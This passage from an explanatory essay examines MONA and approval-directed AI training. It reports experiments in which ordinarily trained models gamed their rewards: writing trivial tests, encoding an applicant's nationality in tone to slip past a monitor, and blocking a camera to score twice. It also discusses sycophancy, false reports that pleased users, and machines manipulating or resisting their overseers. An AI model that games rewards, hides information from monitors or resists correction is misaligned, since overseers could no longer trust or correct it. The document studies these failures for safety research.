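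They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then the program itself. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program earned a reward for passing them. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, followed by programs that did little more than pass them. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is rather artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

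In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through the tone of the rewritten application. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it wrote that the expenses left very little to spare. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

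In one run of this experiment, the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. The monitor's judgement evidently mattered little here, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the benefit of a short horizon than for the value of an overseer's foresight.

In the third setting, a system was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so a system that first blocked the camera could score twice. Systems that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the fully short-sighted one did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's foresight, the system had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons let it do the task well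 without leading it to block the camera.

A later test suggests that good foresight is the harder part to supply. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the released data for a neural-network version of the grid. With ordinary training, the system blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. With MONA, it did so in 0% of cases and did the intended task in 99.9%. But the approval scores in that version came from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced them with scores from models that had learned from examples to recognize good and bad behaviour. The best system trained on these scores never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

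Heath's systems trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, because a system that can barely push a box may not have learned to cheat yet.

MONA can also reduce performance even when it works as intended. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game whose 37th move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A system that needed an expert's approval for each move would have had trouble learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

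### Where the argument stops

The case for using approval this way has three premises.

1. Training teaches a system to influence later ratings only if those ratings count towards the reward for what it does now.
2. The system's present reward depends on a judgement of its present action and not on what happens afterwards.
3. The judge can recognize useful actions without seeing their results.

If the first two are true, training gives the system no reason to influence its judge now to gain approval later. The system can be useful only if the third is true.

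A system can also have reasons to influence the judge that don't come from this training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might pursue long schemes because of a "character" it acquired in other ways, so MONA removes one incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Designers can easily break the premise about the present reward by accident. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval score for a summary came from letting a frozen copy of the model decide on the loan and checking whether the decision was right. The system being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. The researchers therefore object to hindsight feedback for very capable systems, because it ties approval to outcomes the system can arrange. They prefer to have judges look ahead and to counter flattery by other methods.

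Other methods are needed because a reply can please the judge immediately without violating the premises. If praise reliably earns more reward than criticism, training makes praise more common, even if the chatbot does no planning and doesn't detect that it is influencing anyone. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this kind of sycophancy. MONA also would not have prevented the false booking reports described earlier, since users were pleased as soon as they read them.

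Most RLHF already scores one reply at a time, so the sycophancy in earlier sections arose largely without rewards that spanned several replies. MONA would make more difference to a companion chatbot rewarded for a month of ratings, or to an agent that works for hours before anyone judges it.

### Giving the judge more to go on

A developer can reduce immediate flattery by improving the judgement. If people judge a proposed action before the system takes it, the action can't change the judge. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, credits the researcher Abram Demski with a comparison. A machine that maximizes the output of a scoring program has a reason to rewrite the program. But if it scores that plan with its current program, the plan usually scores badly. Similarly, a person who hasn't been brainwashed will usually reject a plan to brainwash them. Alice,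 who wanted to eat healthily, would presumably have rejected her assistant's plan to soothe her worries instead. But a misleading description of a plan can still win approval, and the judge must decide without seeing how the plan turns out.

Judges also miss faults because they lack time or skill, and experts or AI can help with this. Christiano's Hugh may use computers and many assistants, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that developers could commission research teams or set up prediction markets, where people bet on results. But helpers can have their own aims. Traders betting on the loan system's reward might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to unknowingly approve the cheating. The mixed evidence on GPT-4o's advice also suggests that expertise doesn't guarantee foresight.

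Time to reflect helps people correct judgments made in haste or swayed by the brief pleasure of hearing that they are right. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines the target as how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection". A few hours of thought may let someone see through praise, but won't supply facts they lack. Much longer reflection could also change what the person values, so Christiano prefers a period close to ordinary life.

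Nobody can reflect for hours on every reply. A three-hour judgement takes as long as 2,160 five-second clicks, so a developer would collect a few and train a model to predict the rest. Careful judgements are a better target for that model, but it would have fewer examples to learn from.

### Two drives in people

Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI systems might borrow from human motivation, thinks people already have a version of both rewards. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a "sympathy reward", which makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire seem happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. An "approval reward" responds to the same feelings when the other person is thinking about us, and makes us want to be liked and to get credit for helping. This resembles the choice between rewarding a system for how people are and rewarding it for what they express. Byrnes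 attributes both drives to a brain circuit that is still hypothetical, and argues for them mostly from how well they explain everyday behaviour.

Sympathy explains why easing a friend's pain feels like a relief, and why people come to believe that suffering matters in general. It also explains why people look away from suffering. The reward depends on how others seem to be doing, so ignoring a friend, or deciding that the friend is really fine, removes the discomfort as effectively as helping would. Sympathy even gives people some motive to override others' wishes, for example by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks we mostly don't do such things because we also want others' approval, and that desire is usually stronger.

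Approval also affects people who are alone, because they can imagine what someone they admire would think. Byrnes uses this to show that Christiano's design can work in at least one kind of mind. In one example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise later by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he is inclined to drop it. This kind of pride restrains people even when they are confident that nobody will find out.

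Byrnes doubts that sympathy or a desire for admiration would be safe by itself in a very powerful machine. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) warns that a machine with only sympathy might strap everybody to tables on heroin drips, much as Yudkowsky feared Hibbard's would. A machine that wanted future admiration might brainwash people into becoming adoring fans. Byrnes would combine the drives, but sees a problem with learning from real approval. Hugh expresses approval every time he approves, but honesty may not be involved every time, so a machine may learn to come across well instead of being honest. Byrnes has more hope for a machine that dislikes being confused and comes to take pride in clarity, though he does not yet have a plan for building one.

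One commenter on Byrnes's essay about approval-directed agents asks what would correct a machine if its imagined judge drifted away from what is good, since an imagined judge gives no feedback. Another suggests that a machine might seek the approval of copies of itself, whose values could drift away from ours. Elsewhere, a reader points out that people can see what birds prefer without caring whether birds approve of what people eat, and that a machine might regard us in the same way. Another thinks a superintelligence that wanted human approval would be no better than one that wanted smiles.

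Byrnes also worries that human honesty may rest on a slight chance of being caught, which a far more capable machine wouldn't face. Byrnes tentatively answers that some kinds of pride would survive such an imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up correctly. The human example therefore shows that a mind can refuse to deceive its judge, but not that approval from real people would reliably produce such a mind.

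### Ratings that people can take back

However a system plans, people have much more control over the approval they give than over a state the system infers about them. They can see what they clicked, explain why, and change their minds. If a headset registers a racing pulse and a model classifies the wearer as distressed, the wearer may say that they were excited. The developer must then either go back to relying on what people say or overrule the wearer about their own feelings.

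This is a good reason to ask people about their condition instead of inferring it from sensors, but not to prefer immediate ratings to later ones, because people can also inspect and correct a report they give about their lives a month later.

Approval-directed systems make it easier to withdraw a judgement. If Hugh changes his mind, Arthur's estimate of his ratings changes, and so does Arthur's next action. Arthur gains nothing by preventing this, whereas a system that pursues a fixed estimate of Hugh's long-term good may have a reason to stop him from interfering.

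In ordinary RLHF, people have less control than they might expect from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Changing a rating after training doesn't change the model unless the developer trains it again. Users can't see what the reward model learned from their ratings, so they may not know what specifically to object to. And only the person who gave a rating can take it back, even if the reply affected other people.
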